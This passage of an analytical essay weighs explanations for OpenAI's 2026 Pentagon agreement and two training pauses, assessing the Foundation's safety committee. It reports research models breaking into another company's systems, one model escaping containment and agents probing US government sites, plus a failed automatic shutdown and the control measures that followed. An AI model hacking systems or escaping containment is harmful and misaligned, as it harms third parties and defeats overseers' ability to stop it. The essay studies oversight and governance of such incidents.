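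Cost is a poor explanation for the Pentagon agreement. OpenAI's previous Pentagon contract, from June 2025, was worth at most $200 million, or about a day and a half of its 2026 computing bill. OpenAI also announced $110 billion of new investment on the day of the new agreement, so it had no urgent need for a government contract. It might still have wanted the administration's goodwill for other reasons, such as building data centres.

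OpenAI did not need the new structure to take on military work either. It had dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024 and signed the 2025 contract while it was still a capped-profit company.

The timing is strong, though not conclusive, evidence that Anthropic's exclusion created the opportunity. It is less clear that OpenAI was trying to beat a rival. The Pentagon needed a replacement quickly and may have set the pace. Altman also said he had asked it to offer the same terms to every AI company, which a company that mainly wanted to keep Anthropic out would have had no reason to do.

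Altman's admission is strong evidence of haste, because chief executives rarely volunteer such criticism of a deal they have just announced. It supports what his former colleagues said about how he makes decisions, but it doesn't explain why he wanted this agreement. The amendments show that staff and users together could still change a contract within three days, but not stop it.

Neither the Foundation nor its safety committee is known to have reviewed the agreement before OpenAI announced it. The agreement was made so quickly that a thorough review is unlikely, though the committee could have met at short notice. The committee's minutes for the last week of February would show whether a review took place, as would any record of who outside management saw the contract before Friday night.

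### Two pauses in training

The pauses of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the claim that either OpenAI's new corporate form or its race with rivals always makes it less careful.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Form, through investors | No pause, or one just long enough to avoid a scandal |
| Form, through the Foundation | A pause that the safety committee ordered or approved |
| Cost of compute | No pause that leaves expensive chips idle |
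| ChatGPT's success | A pause in research while work on products continues |
| Competition | No pause unless rivals stop too |
| Staff | A pause after protests or resignations |
| Leadership | A pause when Altman and his closest colleagues want one |

In July, after its models broke into another company's systems, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could restart. On 7 August, it disclosed that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

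On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Altman attributed the slowdown to a collection of research observations and said, "I think it is a good time to slow down," according to Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development*.

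The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after another research model got limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that the pause covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI also abandoned that model's training run and planned a new one. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that the company announced the pause on 25 September and said it expected to "hit pause" again. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not disclose until 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier, and outsiders had to rely on the company's own account of how long the pause lasted.

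In September, staff took two and a half hours to stop the run by hand after an automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a new system of safeguards from training to release. A central control can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, regardless of the code researchers have written, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI trains its most advanced models without internet access and monitors all their output. A model must pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and another before release.

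These measures still depend largely on OpenAI's own testing. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Reuters reported that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

Competition explains these pauses less well than it explains the Pentagon agreement. On 14 August Anthropic said that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. OpenAI announced its pause four days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But around the start of September Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training for several weeks after incidents of its own, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).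 If OpenAI had known this privately, it would have expected its own pause to leave it less far behind.

Nolan suggested that the two companies now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to lose customers to a more capable rival. That may be true, but if competition can explain both rushing and pausing, neither is much evidence that competition was the cause.

The corporate form also doesn't always predict less caution. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and a second serious break-in could have ruined a listing. Shareholders with no cap on their gains also have more to lose from a disaster, so they may prefer a two-week pause to a faster release. The investors' version of the argument is therefore hard to test, because a short pause fits it about as well as no pause would.

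A rule that OpenAI wrote before the recapitalisation may explain the August pause better. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promised adequate safeguards during the development of any model with critical abilities, even if nobody planned to release it. Once the company could not rule out such abilities in Astra, continuing as before would have broken the rule. But OpenAI has broken other promises, so the rule alone can't explain why it kept this one.

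The evidence only partly supports the explanation based on the cost of compute. OpenAI accepted delays to its research and moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first. Altman also said the slowdown had moved a significant amount of computing power and many researchers to alignment and monitoring, according to The Deep View. He gave no figure, so we can't tell whether safety teams now get close to the fifth of computing power that OpenAI once promised them. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). That fits the prediction based on ChatGPT's success, as does the release of Astra between the two pauses.

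That summer, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way of slowing AI development. Nolan reported that some people in the industry thought the pauses were a direct result. Several senior safety staff had also left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed the letter, and the company endorsed it within hours. Because staff and leaders wanted much the same thing, it is hard to say which group persuaded the other.

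A delay during the second pause is clearer evidence of the staff's influence. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back a new version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had released the flattering version of ChatGPT despite warnings from its own specialists. The company's legal form had changed between the two decisions, but the danger was also different, since a model that might break into other people's computers is harder to approve despite such warnings than one that flatters people.

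### What the safety committee is known to have done

On paper, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) reported that the committee's power over releases covered Astra, and that its chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on that summer's incidents.

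None of this shows that the committee ordered either pause. OpenAI's account of the August pause does not mention the committee or the Foundation's board. Its November document mentions the committee's oversight in a general description of how decisions work, which does not record what the committee did in August or September.

In November 2025 Kolter had already declined to tell Fortune (2025) whether the committee had ever had to halt a release, because its proceedings are confidential. He also said that the agreements behind the recapitalisation mostly confirmed powers the committee already had. If so, even proof that the committee ordered a pause would not show that the new corporate form was responsible.

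On 9 September 2026, eleven days before the second pause, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 15 percent risk of permanently losing control of AI within three years, and wrote that developers should slow down where necessary. The pause began on the day of the incident that prompted it, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to stop with or without him, though his arrival could have made the committee more willing to intervene.

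Christiano wrote that people should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. For the pauses, the most useful documents would be dated copies of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, the leaders' replies and the committee's minutes. The committee cannot have caused a pause that it heard about only after managers had ordered it. An instruction from the committee that overruled managers who wanted to continue would be very strong evidence of the Foundation's influence.

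OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Training resumed three days later, on 1 October. If OpenAI wrote a safety case for it, that would be another useful document, because the names on it would show who decided it was safe to start again. The Senate's investigation of the July break-in could make some of these documents public, as Musk's lawsuit did with the emails of 2017.
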